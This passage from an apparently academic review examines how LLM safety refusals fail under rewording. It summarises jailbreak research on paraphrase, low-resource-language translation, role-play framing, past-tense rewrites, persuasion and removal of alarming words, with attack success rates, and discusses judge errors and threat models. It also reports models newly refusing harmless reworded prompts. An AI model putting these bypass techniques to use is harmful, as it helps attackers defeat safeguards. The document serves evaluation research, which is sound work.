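The union rate can only rise as researchers add forms. If a model behaved correctly 95% of the time, independently in each form, its group-level accuracy would be 77% with five forms and 36% with twenty. Real failures aren't independent, so accuracy usually falls more slowly than this. Even so, results from studies with different numbers of forms aren't comparable.

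### What the attacker may do

The number of forms is one of several choices about the attacker that can change a result. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers should make these choices explicit before comparing attack success rates. They recommend stating a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

M = (s, 𝒟, 𝒞)

Here s is the true criterion for success, which determines whether a response would count as harmful given the original prompt. 𝒟 is a probability distribution over harmful goals, representing what attackers want and how often. 𝒞 is the set of conditions, including what the attacker knows and what resources are available. For a test of invariance, 𝒞 would also have to include which rewrites the attacker may use.

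A study has only stand-ins for the first two parts, a judge J in place of s and a list of prompts in place of 𝒟. The attack success rate therefore estimates some underlying probability, α, much as a poll estimates how a country will vote. Two rates are comparable only if they are accurate estimates of comparable probabilities.

The prompts used to test a model can be poor examples of harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts included requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven was borderline, and answering two was plainly allowed. Inconsistent behaviour on prompts like these may be unrelated to safety.

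Their most striking example concerns the number of attempts. An earlier study had reported that its new attack succeeded for 89% of goals, against 31% for an established one. The new attack sampled 392 responses to each prompt, under various settings for how randomly the model chooses its words, and a scoring program picked the most promising one. The established attack got a single response. If one attempt has a probability p of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

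1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

If a model complies with a request with probability p = 1% on each attempt, the chance that it complies at least once in K = 392 independent attempts is 98%. That request would almost certainly count as a success for the new attack and a failure for the old one, so the comparison can't show which attack is better.

Repeated sampling is a strong attack by itself. Chouldechova and colleagues sent unaltered harmful prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that made its output very random. At least one response was judged a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study scored 88% on the same model, also with about 50 attempts per prompt. The two studies used different judges, so the gap isn't exact, but most of the other jailbreaks scored below 60%.

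The average success rate for single attempts doesn't determine the success rate over many attempts. Suppose one model gives unsafe answers to one request 20% of the time and to another never, while a second model gives unsafe answers to each request 10% of the time. Both models average 10%. But after 49 attempts per request, an attacker has almost certainly succeeded on only one request with the first model and on both with the second. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect in Llama 2. More random sampling kept the average single-attempt rate roughly the same, except at the extreme, but left fewer prompts with practically no chance of success.

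Testing five rewrites of a prompt also gives the model five attempts. If its responses vary by chance, some intents will look sensitive to wording even when the wording made no difference. Researchers can separate the effect of wording from chance by also sending the original prompt five times, as Zhou and colleagues did. For example, if the union rate were 12% for the five repeats and 15% for the original plus four rewrites, the change of wording would have added only about 3 percentage points.

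### Errors by the judge

The judge adds another source of error. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and let FPR, the false positive rate, be the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected attack success rate for single attempts is

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

In one example, two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is 80% accurate on both, but makes a different mix of mistakes on each. On the first model, it recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. On the second, those figures are 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%, 14 points higher even though the models are equally vulnerable.

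The same thing can happen when one model is tested on two surface forms. If a judge is more accurate on English than on Japanese, or on plain text than on code, its scores can show a difference in behaviour that doesn't exist. Researchers can correct the result by solving the equation for α, but they need the judge's error rates for each form, not just its overall accuracy.

A judge's errors also accumulate in the union rate. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, independently each time, a perfectly safe model tested on five forms of each intent would have a union rate of nearly 10%. With 392 attempts per intent, the rate would be almost 100%.

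*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that real judges make far more mistakes than this under attack. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them (about 22%) harmful. Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of the responses, did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. This result understates the judges' everyday performance, because the selection left out the many plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. But it shows how much an attack can gain by producing many responses and keeping the ones a judge flags as harmful.

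These human labels also use a different criterion from Wu and colleagues'. The labellers counted a response as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail. Wu and colleagues count it only if the instructions would be of some use. The first criterion shows whether the model's refusal training held, and the second is closer to measuring the danger. A response can count as harmful under one criterion but not the other, so researchers have to state which one they use to define success.

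### The case for narrower objectives

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, conclude from problems like these that researchers should attempt less in each study. They start from a general definition of worst-case change. For a model f and an input x, it is

δ\*(x) = max over x̃ ∈ C(x) of d( f(x), f(x̃) )

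where C(x) is the set of inputs the attacker may substitute for x, and d measures the difference between two outputs. For invariance, C(x) would contain the intent-preserving rewrites, and d would be 0 whenever the behaviour was the same.

An attack gives a lower limit on δ\*, because it finds one bad change and there may be worse ones. Only a mathematical proof gives an upper limit, and no one has a practical way to produce useful proofs for large language models. A low attack success rate therefore means only that the attacks tried mostly failed. Readers can conclude little from it unless the study also states what the attackers knew, which changes they could make and how much effort they spent.

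Schwinn and colleagues also see a problem in how outputs are judged. Typical studies combine several kinds of harm in one score and have a language model decide what counts as harmful. Some benchmarks, for instance, treat copying copyrighted text as a failure of robustness, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. The score then mixes how stable a model is with what its developers wanted it to do.

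They propose narrower tasks. One is to test whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which a program can detect much more easily than harm in general. Another is to train a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a particular hidden trigger, and then test whether an attack can extract the key. Because of the trigger, the researchers know in advance that a successful input exists, and nobody has to judge whether the output is dangerous. *A Coin Flip for Safety* takes a similar approach with ReliableBench, a selection of harmful requests for which judges are more reliable.

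A test of invariance can support a similarly narrow claim, such as "With one attempt in each of these five forms, the model gave usable help for 6 of these 300 requests." Other researchers can check this claim, unlike "The model is 98% robust", which leaves out the requests, the forms and the number of attempts.

Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that narrow tests may miss what happens outside the laboratory. Real attackers face whole systems, with filters and account monitoring as well as a model. People also discovered by hand that simple changes of tense or tone got past most of the leading models of the time, which automatic attacks hadn't revealed. A fixed list of rewrites would have missed this too, unless it already included those changes. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend narrow tests to complement open-ended attempts to break real systems.

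## Evidence from paraphrase, changes of style and role-play

Zhou and colleagues tested a fixed list of rewrites while controlling for most of these sources of error. They took 370 harmful requests about physical harm, cyberattacks, fraud and violent crime from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. They tested each request in its original English and in four rewrites: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mix of English and Chinese in one sentence (code-switching), and an indirect or hypothetical question.

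The researchers prepared the rewrites in advance and sent the same ones to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Some earlier studies had asked the tested model to do the rewriting itself. A refusal is then hard to interpret, because the model might have answered the rewritten request if someone else had supplied it. The five models date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may well fail at different rates.

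Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't among the models tested, judged every response. One person also labelled 185 of the responses without seeing Claude's verdicts. Their agreement on whether a response was unsafe had a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.92 for English and a little over 0.8 for Chinese and for the mixture, so the judge worked reasonably well on all three.

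### Failures that move from one wording to another

No rewrite was consistently more dangerous than the original. Zhou and colleagues tested four rewrites on five models and found significant differences in six of the 20 comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. In five of those six, the rewrite led to fewer unsafe answers. The exception was GPT-4o mini, whose rate of unsafe answers rose from 7.6% in English to 13.5% in Chinese. The tests could detect only fairly lopsided effects, so there may be smaller ones in some of the other 14 comparisons.

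These averages are misleading because different requests fail under different wordings. All rates in the table are percentages. A request is "newly unsafe" if it got a safe answer in its original wording but an unsafe one in at least one rewrite. A harmless request is "newly refused" if it was answered in its original wording but refused in at least one rewrite.

| Model | Original wording | Worst single form | Union rate | Newly unsafe | Newly refused |
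|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 13.5 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 12.4 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 15.1 | 20.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.9 | 27.8 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 20.0 | 25.1 | 6.2 | 18.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro best shows the difference between average results and results on individual requests. All four rewrites lowered its average rate of unsafe answers, three of them by about half, but 13.0% of the requests became newly unsafe. The averages don't reveal these new failures because the rewrites also fixed many of the old ones.

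For all five models, the union rate exceeded the rate for the worst single form by 3.3 to 12.9 percentage points. On average, testing a single form revealed 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, and testing three revealed 85%. The failures overlapped across forms. If they had been independent, with each form's failure rate unchanged, the union rates would have been between 26% and 58%.

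Chance explains little of this, at least for two of the models. In the repeated runs on DeepSeek-V3 described earlier, no safe request became unsafe, and the same check on GPT-4o mini gave the same result. The researchers didn't repeat it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest gap. They used the most predictable setting throughout, so a deployed model that chooses its words more randomly would probably fail more often.

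Loss of intent doesn't explain much either. The judge decided that rewrites kept the intent in 94.1% of code-switched prompts, 93.8% of translations, 91.9% of paraphrases and 82.4% of indirect questions. Some of the indirect questions turned a practical request into an abstract one. When Zhou and colleagues dropped every rewrite that failed this check, Gemini 2.5 Pro's union rate fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and the rates for GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 didn't change.

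A more serious limitation is that the researchers cut off each response at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so a long answer could end before it reached anything dangerous. On the Chinese translations, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 58.6% of requests and gave usable harmful help on 7.8%, so at least a third of its responses did neither. Some of those may have been harmful answers that were cut off too early, in which case the true rates of harmful help are higher.

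### The same instability on harmless tasks

The last column of the table suggests that the problem extends beyond safety failures. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, rewriting produced more new refusals of harmless prompts than new unsafe answers to harmful ones. The harmless and harmful prompts cover different subjects, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable, but the effects are similar in size.

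Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, studied cases where a model refuses some paraphrases of a harmless prompt but answers others. They found that a model's overall rate of mistaken refusals can hide where these contradictions occur. The contradictions were spread widely in some models and clustered around particular subjects in others. They also found that stricter models weren't always less consistent.

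Rewording can also impair performance on tasks unrelated to refusal. Maiti and Chowdhury, in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, asked eight small open models to sort 4,000 news items into four topics and return the answer in JSON, a standard format for structured data. They worded the instructions in four equivalent ways. Most models chose the same topic regardless of wording, but the output was often not valid JSON. A Llama 3 model produced valid JSON in 94.7% of its responses to the original instructions and 14.8% of its responses to one of the paraphrases.

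A model can understand a reworded instruction and still carry it out differently. A safety study therefore needs harmless prompts as a control. Without them, general instability under rewording can look like a weakness specific to refusal training.

### Requests without alarming words

Zhou and colleagues found that one rewrite at a time made little difference on average, but Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, found a very large difference. They argue that the standard collections of harmful requests are full of words and phrases that make a harmful purpose obvious, which real attackers would avoid. The collections are also repetitive. At a fairly loose threshold for similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were distinct from all the others, compared with nearly 94% of an equal number of school mathematics problems.

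Golchin and Wetter tested ten models on 207 AdvBench requests, with near-duplicates removed, and on rewrites without the alarming vocabulary. The rewrites were meant to keep the harmful purpose and all the relevant details. On AdvBench, attacks succeeded an average of 3.86% of the time with the original requests and 87.54% with the rewrites. The corresponding rates were 10.55% and 79.10% for HarmBench. For StrongREJECT, which the researchers had not used to design the rewrites, they were 3.54% and 88.06%. After they revised the failed rewrites a few more times, the success rate was at least 90% for every model.

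If these figures measure what they seem to, the models were refusing requests because of their wording far more than their purpose, and a low failure rate on a standard set of test prompts is poor evidence of safety.

### Why the two studies disagree

The choice of models isn't the main reason, since three models appear in both studies. The table gives unsafe answers in per cent.

| Model | Zhou: original | Zhou: union of five forms | Golchin and Wetter: original AdvBench | Golchin and Wetter: reworded AdvBench |
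|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 16.8 | 1.0 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 20.5 | 0.0 | 95.7 |

The two studies' results differ even on the original prompts, although both drew on AdvBench and HarmBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 15.1% of the originals in one study, while in Golchin and Wetter's it failed on none of the AdvBench originals and 0.5% of the HarmBench ones. The judges and settings evidently differed enough to affect the results. But a judge that was too quick to see harm can't explain Golchin and Wetter's result, because they found fewer failures on the originals.

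The kind of rewrite probably explains more of the difference between the two studies' results. A request to steal something still contains a word for stealing after a good paraphrase or a good translation into Chinese. Three of Zhou and colleagues' four rewrites therefore left most of the alarming content in place, while Golchin and Wetter set out to remove it.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, isolated the effect of how openly a harmful request states its aim. Karne put 647 requests into blunt, direct and indirect versions, and had two model judges and two people check that the intent stayed the same. Google's Gemma 4 31B had eight attempts at each version, and a request counted as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 requests in the blunt version, 71 in the direct version and 340 in the indirect version.

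To check that the model wasn't just answering a milder question, Karne had two automatic graders compare its answers with the original request. Of the 344 requests that the model refused in blunt form but answered in a softer one, both graders found at least one harmful answer for 297, or 86%. The 28-fold difference between 12 and 340 somewhat exaggerates the effect, because some of the blunt versions were blunter than anything in the source collections. The model answered 60 of the requests in their original wording, so the indirect version raised the number more than fivefold.

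Zhou and colleagues' indirect questions had no such effect and reduced unsafe answers for three of the five models, possibly because a hypothetical question can still name the harm in alarming words. Their 256-token limit may also have hidden some failures, whereas Golchin and Wetter allowed 4,096 tokens.

The studies also checked intent differently. Zhou and colleagues compared each rewrite with its original, using the same model that judged the responses. Golchin and Wetter didn't check the rewrites separately, but relied on the judge to give a lower score if a response no longer served the original purpose. GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewrites and judged the responses, which carries the risk of shared blind spots described earlier.

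Errors by the judge, GPT-5.1, can't explain most of the increase. Three experts reviewed 100 responses, and the judge agreed with the majority on safety in 90 of them. Even if all ten disagreements were false alarms, correcting for them would lower the success rate by only about ten points. The criterion for success was also stricter for reworded requests than for the originals, because the answer had to be practical as well as unsafe.

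It remains unclear what the rewritten prompts were asking for. A researcher who starts with the original request knows the purpose of the rewrite, but the model receives only the rewrite. If a reader could still tell from the rewrite what the asker wants, a model that refuses the original and answers the rewrite has broken the invariance condition. If the text no longer shows the purpose, the rewrite is a different request under the earlier definition of intent as what the request and its setting show. Answering it might be right for most people who would send it, even though the answer would also help a criminal.

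This distinction doesn't matter on the output view, because the harmful answer is a failure in both cases. Golchin and Wetter's result is therefore stronger evidence that the models produce harmful output than that they treat the same intent inconsistently. Karne's result is better evidence of inconsistency because people compared the versions directly, but the main result is reported for only one model, with a replication on a second.

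### Unfamiliar styles

Newer models have the same weakness, though to very different degrees. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in five literary and scholarly styles, such as bureaucratic or theological prose, and added an interpretive task to each. The benchmark has 7,047 items, and they tested 31 models. Attacks succeeded 3.84% of the time with the original requests and between 36.8% and 65.0% of the time with the rewrites, depending on the style. The overall success rate was 55.75%.

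Individual models gave unsafe answers to between 9.2% of the rewrites (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 81.0% (Gemini 3 Flash). Anthropic's models had the lowest average of any company's, at 16.73%. OpenAI's and Qwen's averaged around 42%, and several other companies' averaged above 65%. A more capable model wasn't necessarily safer. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 30.2% of the rewrites, compared with 22.5% for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

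The absolute figures may be unreliable for several reasons. Galisai and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep the harmful goal but didn't check separately that it had. That model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was also one of the three judges, and all three judges were among the models tested. The judges saw only the response, not the request, and were told to mark a response as unsafe when in doubt. This instruction probably inflated the rates for the rewrites more than the rate for the originals, because a long essay in an odd style leaves more room for doubt than a short refusal.

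Style can mislead automatic judges even when a response is clearly a refusal. *Guarding the Meaning* reports that Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, usually gave reworded refusals a safety score above 0.95 out of 1. But changing only the style of a refusal, for example to pirate slang, moved the score by as much as 0.98.

The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because all the models received the same kind of rewrites and the same judges scored their responses. However, the benchmark has no harmless prompts in the same styles, so Claude's low rate could mean that it recognised the harmful purpose or that it tends to refuse strange prompts.

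Choi and Kwon's test of changing circumstances gives a hint, since it included four of the same models. The brittle safety rate is how often a model sticks to its original choice after new information makes that choice wrong.

| Model | Unsafe answers to restyled requests (%) | Brittle safety rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2 | 43.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2 | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.2 | 17.2 |
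| Grok 4.20 | 77.2 | 18.2 |

The order is almost exactly reversed. The models that resisted restyled requests were slower to respond when the circumstances changed. Four models are far too few to establish a trade-off, and the two tests differ in many other ways. But we would expect this pattern if some of the robustness to style came from a general tendency not to change behavior, which would be the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found in image classifiers.

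### Persuasion

Researchers can avoid much of the doubt about intent by keeping the request the same and changing only how the asker leads up to it. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) did this with seven principles from the psychology of persuasion, such as appealing to authority, flattering the listener or claiming a shared identity. They asked three reasoning models (GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for help making six regulated substances. Every persuasive prompt had a control of similar length and tone that didn't use the principle.

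Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect was positive in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and significant in 19. In a preliminary study, which included a different and easier request, persuasion had raised GPT-4o mini's compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. Meincke and colleagues think the newer models resist better partly because they reason before they answer. In their reasoning, the models sometimes identified the flattery.

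The researchers chose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied, which makes a change easier to detect. These rates therefore don't show how often models help with dangerous chemistry in general.

The controls for the persuasive prompts all concerned the same six substances and went to the same three models, but compliance ranged from 19% with the flattery controls to 57% with the social proof controls (social proof is the suggestion that other people do the same). That 38-point spread is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. The controls differed in format and setting, and some mentioned a chemistry course, so supposedly neutral context can matter more than an attempt to persuade.

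Getting the model to commit itself was the most effective persuasion technique. Compliance rose from 47% to 83% when the model had already helped with a milder request. This technique adds a whole exchange to the conversation, so it's less clear that nothing relevant has changed. Flattery is a purer test because it adds no information about what the answer is for. It raised compliance from 19% to 26%. Even this rise breaks the one-sided rule that unsupported framing should never get a user more dangerous help.

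### A change of tense

The best-known example of this fragility is an older paper, *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024), which rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about the past. Attack success on GPT-4o rose from 1% for the direct requests to 57% with one rewrite and 88% with up to twenty. With a different judge, the last figure was 65%, so the two judges disagreed on at least 23 of the 100 requests.

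The future tense was less effective, with a success rate of 61% for GPT-4o. The gap was much wider for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 53% for the past tense and 5% for the future. The researchers suggest that the training data may have included more examples of harmful requests about the future than about the past, or that the models may have treated historical questions as less harmful.

They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further on past-tense requests paired with refusals. Blocking this one kind of rewording was easy, but it was harder to do so without making the model refuse more harmless requests. When the refusal examples made up 5% of the new training data, attack success fell from 74% to zero, but refusals of borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. At 2%, the model refused only 6% of the harmless requests, but the attack still succeeded on 24% of the harmful ones.

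Whether the past tense preserves intent depends on the answer the asker wants. A historian might also ask how people once did something, and a general account would answer that question properly. The model goes wrong when it replies with instructions that would still work today. Andriushchenko and Flammarion noticed this problem with OpenAI's o1 models. Attacks on them succeeded about 80% of the time, but the answers were often generic and would have been less useful to an attacker.

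### When role-play keeps the intent

The same question is harder to answer for fictional frames, because fiction is a legitimate use of language models and much of it involves crime. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a classification of jailbreak techniques, distinguishes three related devices: giving the model a character to play, presenting the request as part of something respectable such as academic research, and placing the request in a story, joke or imagined scenario. Any of them can be added without changing the wording of the request itself.

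Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, placed unchanged harmful requests inside four role-play settings and tested them on four open models. Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the requests, depending on the model and the collection of requests. With role-play, average refusal rates ranged from 0% to 10.4%.

The comparison is flawed because, for three of the models, only the unframed prompts came with a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant. But the fourth model had no such instruction in either condition, and its refusals also fell sharply. In a further experiment that kept the instruction constant, adding one element of the frame to another raised average harmful compliance by as much as 53.7 percentage points.

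Chowdhury and colleagues also looked inside the models to see whether the role-play frame had hidden the harm. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each request, with the same topic and form, and measured how differently a model represented the two. When role-play had overturned a refusal, 75–80% of the original difference remained while the model processed the request, but only 9–14% remained at the point where the response begins. When the model kept refusing despite the frame, 26–30% remained at that point.

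So the models still represented some difference between harmful and harmless requests, but that difference had less influence on whether they refused. This is good evidence for calling these failures of invariance, because the frame changed the behaviour even though the purpose was visible in the prompt and had some effect inside the model. However, the measurement is only an average over many pairs, and nobody independently checked that the harmless counterparts were well matched.

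These frames left the request intact, but others change it. A useful test is whether the asker would be satisfied with an answer that served the story but left out the information sought in the plain request.

| Request | What a good answer contains | Same intent as the plain request? |
|---|---|---|
| A vet on the radio explains which foods are safe for dogs | The usual list of foods | Yes |
| A vet in a comedy gives terrible advice about feeding dogs | Advice that is wrong | No |
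| A burglar in a novel struggles with a lock while the owner sleeps upstairs | A tense scene | No |
| A locksmith in a novel explains accurately and in full how to open a particular lock | Working instructions | Yes, as far as the lock is concerned |

The burglar's scene needs to make the reader feel the danger of being caught, which it can do without explaining how to open the lock. Skipping the mechanics would satisfy a writer but not someone who wanted to break in. In the locksmith's explanation, the story adds characters but the reader still learns how to open the lock, so a model that withholds those instructions when asked plainly should also withhold them here.

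Whether a fictional frame changes a request also depends on the type of harm. Working instructions are as useful to a criminal inside a story as outside it. A threatening letter does harm when someone sends it to a real person, so a letter from one invented character to another is a different request from a letter to the asker's neighbour, and a model can reasonably write the first and refuse the second. If the "character" has the neighbour's name and address, the request is still for a letter to the neighbour.

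Many requests ask for more than one thing. A novelist may want a scene that is both gripping and technically accurate, and someone who wants only the technical part could send the same prompt. The model can't distinguish these people, but it can often write a convincing scene that would suit most novelists and leaves out the details that would make it usable as instructions.

Under a test that counts only refusals, this response would be inconsistent with refusing the plain request. A better test, as suggested earlier, is to compare how much usable help each response gives towards the harmful goal. By that standard, the fall in refusals that Chowdhury and colleagues found is an upper limit on the damage, and their separate measure of harmful compliance is more relevant.

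Usable help is also hard to judge in fiction. Some of Golchin and Wetter's rewrites moved requests into an invented world, so the judge had to decide whether the answer would work in the real one with reasonable adjustments. On average, any two of the three experts agreed on whether a response was practical only 77% of the time. A high success rate for fictional rewrites therefore depends partly on how much adjustment a judge considers reasonable.

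## Evidence from translation

Translation is in one way the fairest test of the intent-based definition. A model has very little reason to treat a request differently because a Swahili speaker wrote it in Swahili, whereas hiding a request in a role-play is unusual and may be evidence about the person's purpose. Zhou and colleagues found that translation into Chinese significantly increased unsafe answers from only one of five models, but Chinese is among the languages that models handle best. Researchers have found much larger effects in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training.

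### Two studies from 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated the 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. People then labelled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it or unclear. In English, GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the requests. The table gives the results for the four low-resource languages as percentages.

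| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |

The study's best-known figure, a success rate of 79%, is the share of prompts that succeeded in at least one of these four languages. None of the eight better-resourced languages reached 15% on its own.

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, translated their prompts more carefully. Native speakers translated 315 harmful prompts into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample. The resulting dataset, MultiJail, is still in use. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 0.95% of the prompts in English, an average of 5.96% in the other languages, and 10.16% in the three languages with the least training data. For 27.3% of the prompts, it gave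 an unsafe answer in at least one language.

Both groups tested the same version of GPT-4, so the gap between 79% and 27.3% comes from the prompts, the languages, the translations and the labelling. Bengali appears in both studies, and there the rates almost agree, at 13.3% and 12.7%. That suggests the choice of languages accounts for much of the gap, although one language can't settle it. (The two groups didn't even agree on how to classify Bengali. Yong and colleagues called it medium-resource and Deng and colleagues low-resource.)

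OpenAI has replaced that version of GPT-4 many times, so neither study shows how current models behave. Yong and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the unclear answers came from bad translations or from GPT-4's weak command of the languages.

### Ten models in 79 languages

In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) appears to describe an earlier stage of the same study. Welo Data, which sells multilingual evaluation to AI developers, took prompts from five existing collections, including AdvBench and MultiJail. It translated them with commercial software, had people check samples of the translations, and scored more than 210,000 responses with an automatic grader.

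Migone's measure is the bypass rate. For a language ℓ, it is

bypass rate = P( unsafe answer in ℓ | safe answer in English )

The ten models gave unsafe answers in translation to requests they had answered safely in English, at average rates ranging from 21.9% to 44.4% depending on the model.

The condition matters because some models give unsafe answers in English too. Here are two invented models, each tested on 100 harmful requests.

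| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 5 | 50 |
| Unsafe in Swahili | 30 | 55 |
| Safe in English but unsafe in Swahili | 25 | 10 |
| Bypass rate | 25/95 = 26% | 10/50 = 20% |

Model B is more dangerous in Swahili, but translation explains little of this, because 45 of its 55 failures also occurred in English. Subtracting the English rate from the Swahili rate would also be misleading, because the total rose by only 5 while 10 requests became unsafe and 5 became safe. The bypass rate counts only the 10 that became unsafe. It doesn't measure how unsafe the model is in English, so it needs to appear beside the English rate. Chance and grader errors can still inflate the bypass rate, just as they inflate the union rate.

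#### Why the ranking is unstable

Nine of the ten models changed rank when Migone switched between three conditioning schemes, all of which estimate the same quantity. No response changed.

This can happen with the invented models. Suppose that Model A's five English failures are among Model B's 50, so that both models gave safe English answers to the other 50 requests. Someone might reasonably compare the models on those 50 alone. They are probably the most blatant requests, because even Model B refused them, and perhaps only 8 of Model A's 25 new failures fall among them. Model A's bypass rate is then 8/50, or 16%, which looks better than Model B's unchanged 20%.

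Both calculations are correct. The first covers more of what each model does, but it uses different requests for each model. The second uses the same requests for both but leaves out half of them. Migone's result is good evidence that models often fail to refuse translated versions of requests they refuse in English, but it doesn't give good evidence about which company's model is best.

#### Broken translations

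Bypass was concentrated in largely the same language families across models. Welo Data estimated that the odds of an unsafe response were 60–90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones.

Bad translation could also explain that agreement. Translation software tends to degenerate into repetitive or meaningless text in languages that were rare in its training data. All ten models received the same prompts, so broken text in one language family could produce the same pattern in every model. Migone acknowledges that the shared ordering of languages is confounded with degeneration. It is therefore unclear how much of the apparent danger of those languages comes from bad translation.

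The evidence for differences between models is stronger. These differences were statistically significant and persisted under every control Migone applied. Bad translations are a weaker explanation for them, because every model received the same translations.

### Prompts that lose their purpose

If a model answers a prompt safely in English but unsafely in Zulu, this shows that safety training failed to carry over only if the translation preserved the request. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) reports a small check of 19 harmful prompts, out of 256, that GPT-4o had accepted in Latvian. A native speaker found that two of the 19 had become harmless in translation. One, about how a business could take advantage of marginalised groups, had become a question about how a business could use those groups' advantages, and GPT-4o recommended hiring a more diverse workforce.

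Software that scores translation quality may well miss an error like this, since the Latvian sentence is a plausible question on the same topic. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), a study covering five Indian languages, used such a score for every harmful prompt but notes that the score measures adequacy and fluency, not whether the request is still harmful. Native speakers checked harmfulness separately on a small sample.

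Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, estimated how much bad translation matters. They ran 16 models at several settings, 61 configurations in all, on MultiJail and collected ten responses to every prompt in every language, about 1.9 million in total. They analysed the results with item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates the ability of students from the difficulty of exam questions. In their version, the models are the students and a safe answer is a correct one. Written with letters that don't clash with earlier ones, the probability that model j answers prompt i safely in language L is

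P(safe) = σ( aᵢ · [ (rⱼ + dⱼ,L) − (hᵢ + g_L + tᵢ,L) ] )

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with larger numbers giving higher probabilities. The first bracket describes the model, with r for its general robustness and d for its adjustment in language L. The second describes the task, with h for the prompt's difficulty in English, g for the extra difficulty of the language, and t for any remaining difficulty of that prompt in that language. The factor a reflects how sharply a prompt separates robust models from weak ones. Zhang and colleagues set d, g and t to zero for English. A model would be invariant under translation if these three terms also cancelled out in every other language.

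Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in t. Still, a few severe mistranslations, confirmed by native speakers, produced some of the most extreme values. Other extreme values came from prompts that were perfectly translated but depended on a concept specific to one culture. Bad translation therefore seems to distort the values for individual prompts much more than the averages, at least in MultiJail. But native speakers wrote those translations, so the 1% figure may not apply to machine-translated collections like Migone's.

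A small test with machine-translated prompts provides similar evidence. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 to the 375 translations into five other languages. Keeping only prompts on which two translation programs roughly agreed changed the rate of unsafe answers in any language by at most 2.4 percentage points. However, two programs can make the same translation mistake, and the answers were judged by a small classifier that nobody checked in those languages.

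### Models that don't understand, and answers that don't help

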